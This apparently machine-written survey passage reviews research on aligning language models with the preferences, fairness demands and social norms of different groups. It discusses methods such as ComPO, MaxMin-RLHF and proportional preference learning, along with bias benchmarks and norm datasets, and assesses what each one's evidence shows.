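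The trained models were also more accurate for eight countries absent from their training data, with an average gain of 5.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. In another test, Zhu and colleagues switched only the respondents' income between high and low. The trained models changed their answers about religion or trust less often than the original models did, which suggests that they relied less on a single characteristic.

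Zhu and colleagues' "high-consensus" label for their data is misleading, because only about a third of the samples had a profile that more than one person shared. In the rest, the consensus was one person's answer. The main test also came from the filtered data, so it left out the profiles whose members disagreed. DVMap is therefore better evidence that a model can predict answers from a detailed description of a person than that it can represent a community whose members disagree.

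### Training on feedback

Survey answers show what people think, but not which chatbot responses they like. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead uses votes on Reddit, a website divided into thousands of forums called subreddits. Its dataset, ComPRed, has about 1.37 million training comparisons from 187 subreddits on politics, history, finance, science, and gender and sexuality.

Each comparison consists of a posted question and two replies to it. The preferred reply had to be the later of the two and have at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Early replies collect more votes because more people see them, so a later reply that still gets more upvotes is probably one the forum liked.

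ComPO modifies DPO slightly by putting the subreddit's name in front of the question throughout training. The same reply can then count as good in one subreddit and bad in another, whereas ordinary DPO would merge the two judgments.

Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with and without the names. They then asked GPT-4 which of two replies would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. They also ran ComPO with the name of a random subreddit on the same broad topic, to check whether it was following the right community:

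| Topic | ComPO preferred to ordinary DPO | Right name preferred to random name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

A rate of 50% would mean no difference. The model followed the community's name, most clearly in politics, but the effect was modest. One reason is that the question often reveals the community. The name helped more when the community was hard to guess from the question.

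Human judges gave a similar result across eight subreddits, preferring ComPO's reply 46.5% of the time and ordinary DPO's 37.1%. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Many of the judges were not regular members of the subreddit and had only browsed it for a few minutes to learn what its members liked. Judges also flagged fewer of ComPO's replies as gibberish (14.2%, compared with 18.8% for DPO), which may account for some of its lead.

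Most companies don't have forum votes on their chatbot's replies, but they do have conversations. Group Preference Alignment, which Mondal, Stokes and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group Preference Alignment*, extracts a list of criteria from them. The main example compares experts with novices:

1. A program marks where a user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied, for example by thanking the chatbot.
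2. A language model suggests what the user liked or disliked about the response.
3. The system sorts these explanations by group and by what the user was trying to do, such as fix a program or learn a concept.
4. A language model compares the two groups, lists the differences and rates each from 1 to 5. The system keeps those that score above a threshold.

In programming, for instance, experts may want a short debugging strategy, while novices want the underlying concept explained. If both groups want the same thing for some task, the list is empty and the chatbot treats them alike. The survey methods lack this safeguard because they give each group a different answer whether or not the difference matters.

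A developer can use the criteria in two ways. One is to add the relevant criteria to the prompt during a conversation, which requires no training. The other is to train a separate model for experts on new preference pairs. To make each pair, a language model takes a response that an expert liked and rewrites it to suit a novice, and the rewrite becomes the rejected response.

Mondal and colleagues tested both versions on conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and Microsoft Copilot. Both versions did better than an unmodified model, a model that was told the user's persona, and a model with a fixed set of preferences. They also kept their scores on standard tests of general ability. Language models playing the part of the user judged these comparisons, which is weak evidence because their ability to play a role is itself in doubt. The conference version of *Group Preference Alignment*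 also reports human evaluations that favoured the method.

### Combining specialised models

A developer can also train a separate small model for each community and have a larger model consult them. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does this with six versions of Mistral-7B, each trained on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. The method needs text that a community writes or reads, but no survey answers or preference comparisons.

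Each small model first comments on the user's question. The large model then uses these comments according to the kind of pluralism the developer wants. For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested group and bases its response on that. For distributional pluralism, it works out an answer distribution from each comment, then averages the distributions, weighting each by the size of its community.

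The researchers compared this system with the large model alone, the large model prompted to give diverse views, and a version that sent each question to the most suitable small model. When asked to answer OpinionQA questions as a member of a given group, the system chose the group's most common answer more often than any of these alternatives. Its accuracy was 50.8% with Llama 2 13B, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative, and 56.4% with ChatGPT, compared with 53.1%. The improvement was largest for political parties, as one would expect from small models trained on political sources.

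Choosing a group's most common answer is easier than matching its full range of opinions. If 55% of a group choose one answer and 45% another, a model that always gives the first has perfect accuracy on the most common answer but leaves out the views of almost half the group. When Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism on OpinionQA, it reduced errors about the most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%. But its average distance from the groups' answer shares was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for giving every answer the same probability.

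Running several models for every question takes a lot of compute, but the design makes it easy to add a community later. The developer trains one more small model and leaves the others unchanged. The large model can also be a commercial one that the developer cannot retrain.

### Who counts as the group?

Each method relies on a definition of the group, which limits what a good result can show. SubPOP and DVMap use demographic labels, so anyone can check the model against a survey. A good match supports a claim about how people with that label answer on average, but it doesn't show that they share an outlook. Zhu and colleagues found wide disagreement among Americans on nearly half of the survey's questions, and religion, income or occupation often predicted a person's values better than country did. Kambhatla and colleagues found that models matched middle-income people less well than those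 with high or low incomes, perhaps because having a middle income predicts little about a person's opinions.

A group's members also may not want a chatbot to express their opinions, even if it can match them. The Americans consulted for Collective Constitutional AI, for example, asked for impartiality.

People chose to join ComPO's communities, and their votes show directly which replies they reward. The votes are good evidence that a model suits a particular forum, but much weaker evidence that it suits the wider group the forum's name suggests. Votes on r/Conservative, for example, come from conservatives who use Reddit and vote there, along with anyone else who votes. Reddit also publishes only vote totals, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each forum as if its members agreed. This repeats the problem of pooled training on a smaller scale, because the preferences of a minority within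 the forum can disappear.

A person's role, such as expert or novice, depends on the situation. A programmer may be an expert when fixing code and a novice when filing taxes. If a model adapts its response well to a role, this therefore shows that the response is useful for a task, but doesn't show anything about anyone's values. Roles are also less likely than nationality or religion to lead to stereotypes, although a model that mistakes an expert for a novice would still explain basics the expert already knows.

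Researchers can also look for groups in the data instead of naming them in advance, as Collective Constitutional AI did using Polis. Such groups can reveal disagreements that demographic labels miss. But their members agree because the method put similar people together, so their agreement is not evidence of a real community. The group may also have no name its members would recognise and no one who could speak for it.

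Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They argue that demographic traits are only indirect signs of what people value, so they instead describe simulated respondents by their values, using answers to the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's two value dimensions. For each population, they sample many value profiles, have a language model answer as each one, and combine the results. Using the ten questions improved predictions for every country on average, but no single set of values described all countries equally well. For example, a measure of how far people put self-expression ahead of economic and physical security greatly improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened those for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

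## What does alignment require when it is treated as a question of fairness?

A model can be unfair to a group by writing things that demean or stereotype its members, or by giving their preferences too little weight when people disagree about what it should write. Researchers study the two problems with different data and methods, and solving one doesn't solve the other. For example, a model trained on a forum's votes might learn that members enjoy jokes about immigrants. It would then follow that community's preferences faithfully while demeaning people outside it.

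### When a group is the subject of the text

To test how a model writes about a group, someone first has to decide what counts as harm. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) asked the people affected. They surveyed 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults about the stereotypes and biases that had harmed them, using a broad definition of harm that included emotional distress, violence and lost opportunities. The researchers read all the answers, turned the most common themes into 182 phrases, and combined these with names, identities and 11 sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs of sentences.

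One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to LGBTQ+ people, and the other applies the same stereotype to straight or cisgender people (those who are not transgender). One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test compares how probable the model finds the two. For a model that predicts text from left to right, a sentence's score is

Σ log P(word | the words before it), summed over the words that both sentences share

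The sum leaves out the word for the identity, so a model doesn't look biased just because one identity's name is rarer than the other's. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about LGBTQ+ people scores higher, so a score of 50 means no overall lean.

The 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested had an average score of 66.5, meaning they favoured the sentence about LGBTQ+ people about twice as often as the other. All 20 scored above 50, but a moderate overall score could hide large differences between identities. The medium-sized version of GPT-2, for example, scored 55.8 overall, but 27.2 on sentences about transgender people and 97.3 on sentences about asexual people.

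The researchers then trained 16 of the models further, either on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or on tweets about them. The average score fell to 57.2 with news and 49.5 with tweets, against an ideal of 50. Half the models trained on tweets ended up below 50, one of them at 36.7, so they leaned the other way. The average distance from 50 fell from 16.5 to 9.2 with news and 7.5 with tweets, so both helped, but the tweets' advantage was much smaller than the average scores suggest. Felkner and colleagues think the tweets worked better because community members wrote them, but they selected the tweets by hashtag and bill number, so other people may have written some of them.

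These models are old and small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The survey method is still useful, although most respondents were American, and older people and several ethnic minorities were underrepresented.

*FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 5,000 examples of AI-generated English text, which people labelled for harms relating to gender and sexuality. The researchers defined the harms, chiefly stereotyping and demeaning, and annotators applied the definitions. The dataset also accounts for disagreement among annotators.

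Even detailed definitions can produce labels that are hard to interpret. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), under FairPrism's guidelines a harmful statement was rated "very" demeaning or stereotyping if it targeted a social group, and "somewhat" if it targeted an individual who might belong to one. A vicious remark about one gay man could receive a lower rating than a mild generalisation about gay men, so a developer who eliminated the highest-rated outputs first might leave the vicious remark for later.

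A test based on asking a community is more likely to cover harms its members have experienced, but it can miss harms that the respondents don't mention. Researchers' definitions are easier to apply to new text, but they may not match what the group finds harmful. Using AI to write the examples adds another step between the test and the people it concerns. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), for example, uses language models to add paraphrases and alternative stereotypes to BiasShades, an existing dataset of stereotypes.

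### When groups are the source of preferences

If groups want different things from a model, treating them fairly requires a rule for how much each group's preferences count. The city example from the discussion of pooled training shows how such rules differ. Group A, with 70% of residents, values closing the centre to cars (x) at 1, closing it with exemptions (z) at 0.7 and changing nothing (y) at 0. Group B, with 30%, values x at 0, z at 0.6 and y at 1. Group B's value for x was −2 in the earlier discussion, but is 0 here so that all values fall between 0 and 1.

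| Rule | What the model gives | Value to A | Value to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | x always | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Maximin, one response | z always | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Maximin, mixtures allowed | z 91%, y 9% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Proportional lottery | x 70%, y 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Maximizing average value selects x, although group B gets nothing from it. Maximin, which maximizes the value to the worst-off group, selects z, which lowers average value by only 0.03. If the model can vary its responses, maximin has it give y instead of z about 9% of the time, which raises group B's value from 0.6 to 0.64 but lowers group A's from 0.7 to 0.64.

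The proportional lottery gives each group's favourite response as often as the group's share of the population. It is hard to defend on these numbers, because always giving z would leave group A just as well off and double group B's value. The lottery ignores second choices, so it cannot find a compromise. But it still gives each group's favourite some of the time, and it doesn't require measuring how strongly people feel.

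Maximin needs more information than the other two rules. To find the worst-off group, a developer must compare levels of value between groups, and preference comparisons do not reveal these levels. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between a person's values affect that person's choices, so adding 1 to all of group B's values would not change its predicted choices. But x would then be worth 1 to both groups, and maximin over single responses would switch from z to x, the response group B likes least. The highest-average rule would still pick x, because the change adds the same amount to every response's average. A developer who uses maximin must therefore justify both the choice of groups and the zero point of each group's scale.

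### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned maximin into a training method. It doesn't require anyone to label the groups in advance, but the developer must choose how many to look for. The method starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
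2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

Once the groups stop changing, the algorithm starts training the language model. In each round, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score, then updates the language model to raise that score. A different group may be the worst off in the next round.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but did not make them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This test was relatively easy because a review can satisfy both preferences, whereas the two groups in the city want incompatible things.

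For a larger test, GPT-4 played the part of users with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on pooled data, varying the ratio of the two groups, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
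| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the reward model was already slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the minority's choices.

The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, for three pairs of groups, and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the original model. When the training data was pooled at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the trained model won 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. With MaxMin-RLHF it won 56% to 60%, and it did no worse when judged by the majority's preferences. However, the users in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment appear to have been evenly divided between the groups, so the model trained on data pooled at 1:1, which won 52% to 54%, is a fairer baseline. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over that model was 2 to 8 percentage points on 50 test prompts, with an AI model as both user and judge.

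Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar principle to DPO. Each prompt includes the name or a description of the user's group, and training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random comparison and note which group it came from.
2. Measure the loss, meaning how badly the model predicts the choice.
3. Raise that group's weight, by more if the loss is large.
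4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, by more if the group's weight is large.

The third step multiplies the group's weight by

e^(η × loss / the group's share of the data)

where η sets how quickly the weights change. All the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Dividing by the group's share prevents a small group from losing influence because the algorithm picks its comparisons less often.

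MaxMin-RLHF trains one model to give everyone the same mix of responses, so the mix has to be a compromise between groups. If the prompt included the user's group, the model could recommend x to group A and y to group B, which would give both groups a value of 1. Fairness would then mean predicting every group's preferences equally well. This works for advice to individuals, but it doesn't determine what a chatbot should say when the user's group is unknown or when it must write one statement for the whole city.

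Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with poll answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the same kind of training without group weights, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served. But the training data treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected, so the model didn't learn how many people disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst-served group can reduce average performance.

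A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree with each other, even if the model doesn't neglect them. If members of a group split evenly on every comparison, even a perfect model has an average logistic loss of 0.69. If 95% of another group agree each time, the loss can fall to 0.20. The algorithm could therefore keep giving more weight to a divided group even when the model can't serve it better.

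### Giving each view its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, pursue proportionality instead. They want a training method to satisfy four axioms, or basic requirements:

- **Monotonicity:** if people rank a response higher than before, the model does not become less likely to give it.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the model favours it.
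- **Population-proportional alignment:** the chance of each response is at least some fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** the size of a group limits how likely it can make its favourite response by misreporting its preferences.

RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model satisfies only the first two. Nash learning satisfies only Pareto efficiency. The proportional lottery satisfies all four, with a perfect α of 1. But a developer can't compute it from pairwise comparisons, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparisons.

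Kim and colleagues therefore work out how many people could rank each response first. If only 30% of people prefer z to x, at most 30% can have z as their favourite. For each response, the limit u is its lowest share of wins against any other response, and the model gives each response with probability

u / (the sum of u over all responses)

In the city, u is 0.7 for x and 0.3 for both z and y. The method divides each by their sum, 1.3, so it gives x about 54% of the time and z and y about 23% each. Group A gets 0.70 on average and group B gets 0.37. Group B does better than in the lottery because the method cannot rule out that some people rank z first, so it sometimes gives z, the compromise, by accident. Always giving z would still be better for group B and no worse for group A. This result doesn't violate Pareto efficiency as defined above, because that axiom compares single responses,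 and for any two of x, y and z, some people prefer one and some prefer the other.

Group B could also try to manipulate the result by pretending to like z least. The limit for z would fall to 0, and the chance of y would rise from 23% to 30%, which is group B's share of the population. But group B's average value would fall from 0.37 to 0.30, because the compromise, z, would no longer be chosen. In any population, a group of this size could raise the chance of its favourite to at most 65%. Under pooled RLHF, by contrast, a minority can sometimes make its favourite the only response.

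Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A response that beats every alternative by a majority, as x does, is a Condorcet winner, and many voting theorists think a good rule should always choose it. Any method that does so gives the minority's favourite no chance. Kim and colleagues added a setting, β, that gradually moves the method from proportionality towards the majority's choice.

They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate in this test is how often people prefer the method's choice to a random film:

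| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method (β = 0) | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality reduced performance considerably here, but much less when the researchers trained a small Qwen model on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that differed in preferred style or level of expertise. For style, α was 0.50 with the new method and 0.38 with DPO, and the win rate against the original model fell by less than a point. For expertise, α rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Kim and colleagues note that measuring α is difficult when another AI model has to judge which group a response suits.

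With M possible responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. With ten responses, that limit is 0.2, so a view that half the population holds might appear only 10% of the time.

### Do reward models fit some groups better than others?

The choice between these rules would matter less if reward models already predicted every group's preferences equally well. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models using the chatbot ratings in PRISM. For each pair of responses that a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model preferred the same one. They then took the gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups:

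| Groups defined by | Range of gaps, in percentage points | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The differences by ethnicity, location and religion are too consistent across models to be due to chance. The size of the largest gaps is less reliable, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow when there are many groups and some are small. One reward model's 10.1-point gap by religion was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that religion matters twice as much as ethnicity.

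A reward model may agree less with one group than with another because it learned from too few of that group's members, as Li and colleagues suspect. The group's members may also disagree more among themselves, which would limit how well any single reward model could match them. More data would help in the first case, but in the second it would help only if the model could distinguish between the group's members.

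Training data seems to matter a lot. Two reward models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, differed markedly in how evenly they matched the groups. Larger reward models tended to have smaller gaps, but they also learned from different data. The largest of the nine had the widest gap by religion. Li and colleagues propose a way to retrain reward models so that they give more equal treatment to responses that represent different groups.

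### Whose feedback to collect first

One way to improve a reward model that fits some people badly is to collect more of their judgments, but human feedback is expensive. Developers increasingly use an AI model to predict each person's preferences, and they ask people about only some comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose fairly which comparisons to ask people about.

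They score how well the training data represents each person by subtracting the average squared error of the AI's predictions from 1. A human answer reduces the error on that comparison to zero. Since no one knows the error before asking, the researchers estimate it by comparing the AI's prediction with those of three other models. The priority of a question is then approximately

expected improvement × the person's weight × (the person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

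The last factor determines how much the method favours people whose preferences the data represents badly. At ρ = 1 it has no effect, and the method maximises the weighted average. As ρ becomes very negative, the method approaches maximin. At ρ = −5, a question for someone with a score of 0.7 has about 2.5 times the priority of an equally informative question for someone with a score of 0.9. A developer can use each person's weight to favour a chosen group, such as the students an educational chatbot is meant for.

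Ding and colleagues tested the method on synthetic people, each with a written profile. They could buy true answers to 20% of the comparisons and used AI predictions for the rest. These are the scores, as percentages, for the collection of profiles from Africa:

| Choice of questions | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
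| New method, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, chosen group counts double, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing informative questions helped everyone. Giving the chosen group extra weight then raised its score by another four points, with little harm to the rest. This result depended on the setting of ρ. In a separate test at ρ = 1, doubling the weight directed more than a third of the questions to that group, which was only a tenth of the population, and the data represented other people less well.

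The researchers then trained a language model on the mixed data. At the settings in the last row, it achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from a full set of true answers. A method that asked about the comparisons the AI was least certain of achieved 40% to 49%. Thirteen human raters also ranked the first model's written responses higher on average than those from random selection.

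But the choice of fairness settings made almost no difference to the trained model. Ding and colleagues varied the settings in two regions, and each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. The method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points. In this experiment, asking informative questions mattered more than deciding whose preferences should have priority. This may be because the model learns patterns that many people share, so one group's answers also improve its predictions for others.

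### Can a model satisfy every standard of fairness?

Even a developer with perfect data may have to choose between standards. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the best-known result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). It concerns systems that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. They consider three conditions:

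- **Calibration:** among people in any group with a score of 0.6, 60% repay.
- **Balance among those who repay:** their average score is the same in every group.
- **Balance among those who do not repay:** their average score is also the same in every group.

All three can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate or the system predicts perfectly. Suppose a share p of a group repays. Let s₁ be the average score of those who repay and s₀ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

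p = p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₀

The balance conditions require s₁ and s₀ to be the same for every group. The equation can then hold for two different values of p only if s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

This conflict affects language models when they screen applicants or estimate whether a message is abusive. It doesn't directly apply to advice about car-free streets, because no later event shows which answer was right. Even where the conflict applies, it only prevents a system from satisfying all the conditions exactly. A system can come close when groups have similar rates or its predictions are very accurate, and a developer can decide which condition matters most for a particular use.

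There is little agreement on how to make that decision. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that communities can have conflicting notions of fairness, and that researchers usually choose which concerns to measure in an ad hoc way. The three rules for weighing preferences raise the same problem because they lead to different responses in the city, even with complete information.

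In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), Anthis and colleagues argue more broadly that existing technical definitions of fairness either don't extend logically to general-purpose models or are infeasible to apply, because there are too many combinations of populations, uses and personal characteristics. Simple arithmetic supports the point about feasibility. If each of the nine characteristics that Li and colleagues examined had only four possible values, there would be 262,144 combinations, many more than PRISM's 1,500 participants.

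The objection is strong against any claim that a model is fair to everyone in every use, but much weaker against narrower claims. Brodkey and colleagues' method, for example, limits the loss for every group on a specified list. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend developing evaluations for particular contexts with the people affected. In FairPrism's documentation, Microsoft makes a similarly limited claim, describing the dataset as less suitable for languages other than English, harms specific to countries outside the United States and Canada, and harms unrelated to gender and sexuality.

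## What does alignment require when it is treated as a matter of social norms?

The fairness rules in the previous section start from each group's preferences, but a social norm depends on what people expect of one another. A model can therefore learn a group's preferences accurately and still give its members advice that breaks the group's norms.

### A norm is not a shared preference

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed the account of norms that Dönmez and Falenska consider especially relevant to alignment. On this account, a rule is a social norm if enough people in a group prefer to follow it as long as they hold two beliefs:

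- **Empirical expectation:** most others follow the rule.
- **Normative expectation:** most others think that people ought to follow it, and may disapprove of those who don't.

The preference for following the rule depends on both beliefs, so people who lose either one may stop following it. A shared habit, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain, doesn't depend on whether the neighbours do the same.

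Suppose 100 households live on a suburban street where almost everyone mows the front lawn each week:

| Households | What they would like | If they think others mow and expect it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A short lawn | Mow | Mow |
| 70 | To let the grass grow, but not to be the odd one out | Mow | Let it grow |
| 10 | To let the grass grow | Let it grow | Let it grow |

Ninety households mow, but a poll of preferences would find that eighty would rather let the grass grow. A chatbot trained on that poll might advise a new resident to stop mowing, and the resident would then break a rule that nearly everyone on the street follows.

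To find the norm, a survey has to ask people what their neighbours do, what their neighbours think they should do, and what they themselves would do if their neighbours neither did it nor expected it. With those answers, a chatbot could tell the new resident that the neighbours expect a mown lawn and that many of them would be glad to stop mowing. Whether the norm is good is a separate, moral question.

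### How norms become training data

Much of the early work used written rules that Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Social Chemistry 101*. They gathered 104,000 everyday situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each situation, crowdworkers wrote one to five "rules of thumb", such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. This produced 292,000 rules.

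A single situation can bring up conflicting rules. When someone punches a friend who stole from them, two rules apply: it is unacceptable to injure a person, and it is OK to want revenge.

The workers also labelled each rule, and the action it judges, on 12 attributes. These included how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree with the rule, whether the action is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. Workers thought that some good or bad actions were up to the individual, and that people felt strong cultural pressure about some morally neutral ones.

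These labels capture only part of a norm as Bicchieri defines it. The estimate of how many people would agree is close to a normative expectation, but no label records how many people follow the rule or how many would stop if others did. For the suburban street, such a dataset might contain "You should mow your lawn" with a high level of agreement, without showing that 70 households would rather not mow.

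Forbes and colleagues limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America. CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) compared the project's rules with Chinese ones in *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, which Shen and colleagues cite as their example of research on social norms. CH-Wang and colleagues translated the American situations into Chinese and searched for similar questions on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. GPT-3 then extracted rules from the most upvoted answer, chose the one most relevant to each American rule, and labelled the two as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated.

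Three of the researchers, each with at least ten years' experience of both cultures, checked the results. They had to correct the label in 38.1% of cases, so the unchecked output would have been a poor guide to how the two cultures differ. The final dataset has 3,069 pairs:

| Relation between the American and Chinese rules | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1,059 | 35% |
| Conflict | 432 | 14% |
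| Unrelated | 1,578 | 51% |

Among the related pairs, 71% agree and 29% conflict. In one conflicting pair, a student tells a teacher that a classmate cheated. Under the American rule it's wrong to be a tattle-tale, while under the Chinese one reporting the cheating is not wrong. These figures compare two websites' users more directly than two countries. For example, more than 80% of Zhihu's users have a university degree, and an answer can win upvotes for wit as well as for being widely accepted.

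A developer can use such data to change what an AI system does. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* with text adventure games, in which a player types commands and reads what happens next. Some of these games reward bad conduct. In *Zork*, the player gains points for breaking into a house and taking things from it, so an agent trained only to score points learns to do the same.

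The researchers used Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday conduct, including those from Social Chemistry. Delphi was too large to consult at every move, so they used it to train a model about a hundredth of its size to suggest actions. This small model learned from records of other games, and each recorded action counted in proportion to

1 − (the probability, according to Delphi, that the action is bad)

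If Delphi gave stealing a lantern a 90% chance of being bad, that example counted a tenth as much as an example of a blameless action. The agent then learned to play by choosing among the small model's suggestions, which rarely included harmful actions. It completed 4% more of the games than the previous best agent, and behaved harmfully 25% less often than agents trained with other strong alignment methods.

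The measure of harm was imprecise, however, because it relied on existing labels that ignored context. Breaking into a house, for example, always counted as bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 of the labelled moments along with the events leading up to them. The workers agreed with the label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but on all the details, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore used only the good-or-bad labels.

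A rule that leaves out the conditions a norm depends on can be misleading. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which generates cultural norms for use in alignment, therefore scores each one partly on whether it keeps the conditions and exceptions of a reference norm.

### When a custom and a preference conflict

Suppose a guest at a dinner in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models handle such cases in *Whose Norms?*. They took customs from two collections, one covering 75 countries and the other 149, and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicted with each custom. They then asked six models to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

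Each case had three versions. In the first, the guest wanted to depart from the custom and the host wanted to keep it. In the second, their wishes were reversed. In the third, both preferred to ignore it.

Mistral's model almost always followed the custom, while Llama and GPT-5.4-mini were the most willing to allow the preference. Most models allowed the preference more often when both people wanted to ignore the custom, but Mistral's still followed the custom. On Bicchieri's account, following it is a mistake if the two people know each other's wishes and nobody else is affected, because the guest no longer has reason to expect the host's disapproval. The model had learned the custom as a fixed rule, but not the expectations that give people a reason to follow it.

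The country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for people's age and 0.7% for their gender. The models' choices favored personal preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and custom more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. Some societies do enforce their norms more strictly than others, but Borah and colleagues warn that the pattern may also come from stereotypes in the training data. The models were also more lenient towards foreigners than towards people from the country in question.

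To compare the models with people, the researchers recruited 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each of 63 scenarios, participants said what they would do themselves and what others would consider socially appropriate. The gap between the two is

(share who would depart from the custom) − (share who think departing from it is appropriate)

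People in Brazil and India were more willing to break the custom than they thought appropriate. People in Britain were slightly more willing, and people in the United States and South Africa were less willing. Overall, the gap between willingness and perceived appropriateness was modest.

This result does not show that personal preferences are a good enough guide to norms, because participants reported what they would do, not what they would like to do. On the suburban street, the 70 reluctant households would say that they would mow and that mowing is appropriate, so the gap between their two answers would be zero. The study therefore cannot detect norms that people follow but privately dislike, and those are the norms on which a poll of preferences would mislead a developer most.

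Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they know of exceptions and local differences that outsiders miss. If so, a dataset with one rule per custom and country probably makes norms look more settled than they are. Targeted alignment using such data could produce a model that enforces a custom many of the country's own people treat as optional.

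The models were better at matching the majority's choice than at recognising which customs people disagreed about. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the disagreement among people was 0.24. Telling the models to answer as someone of a participant's country, age and gender reduced Qwen's average error in estimating how many people would depart from a custom from 0.188 to 0.146, but raised DeepSeek's from 0.092 to 0.128.

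### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road even if its passenger is in a hurry.

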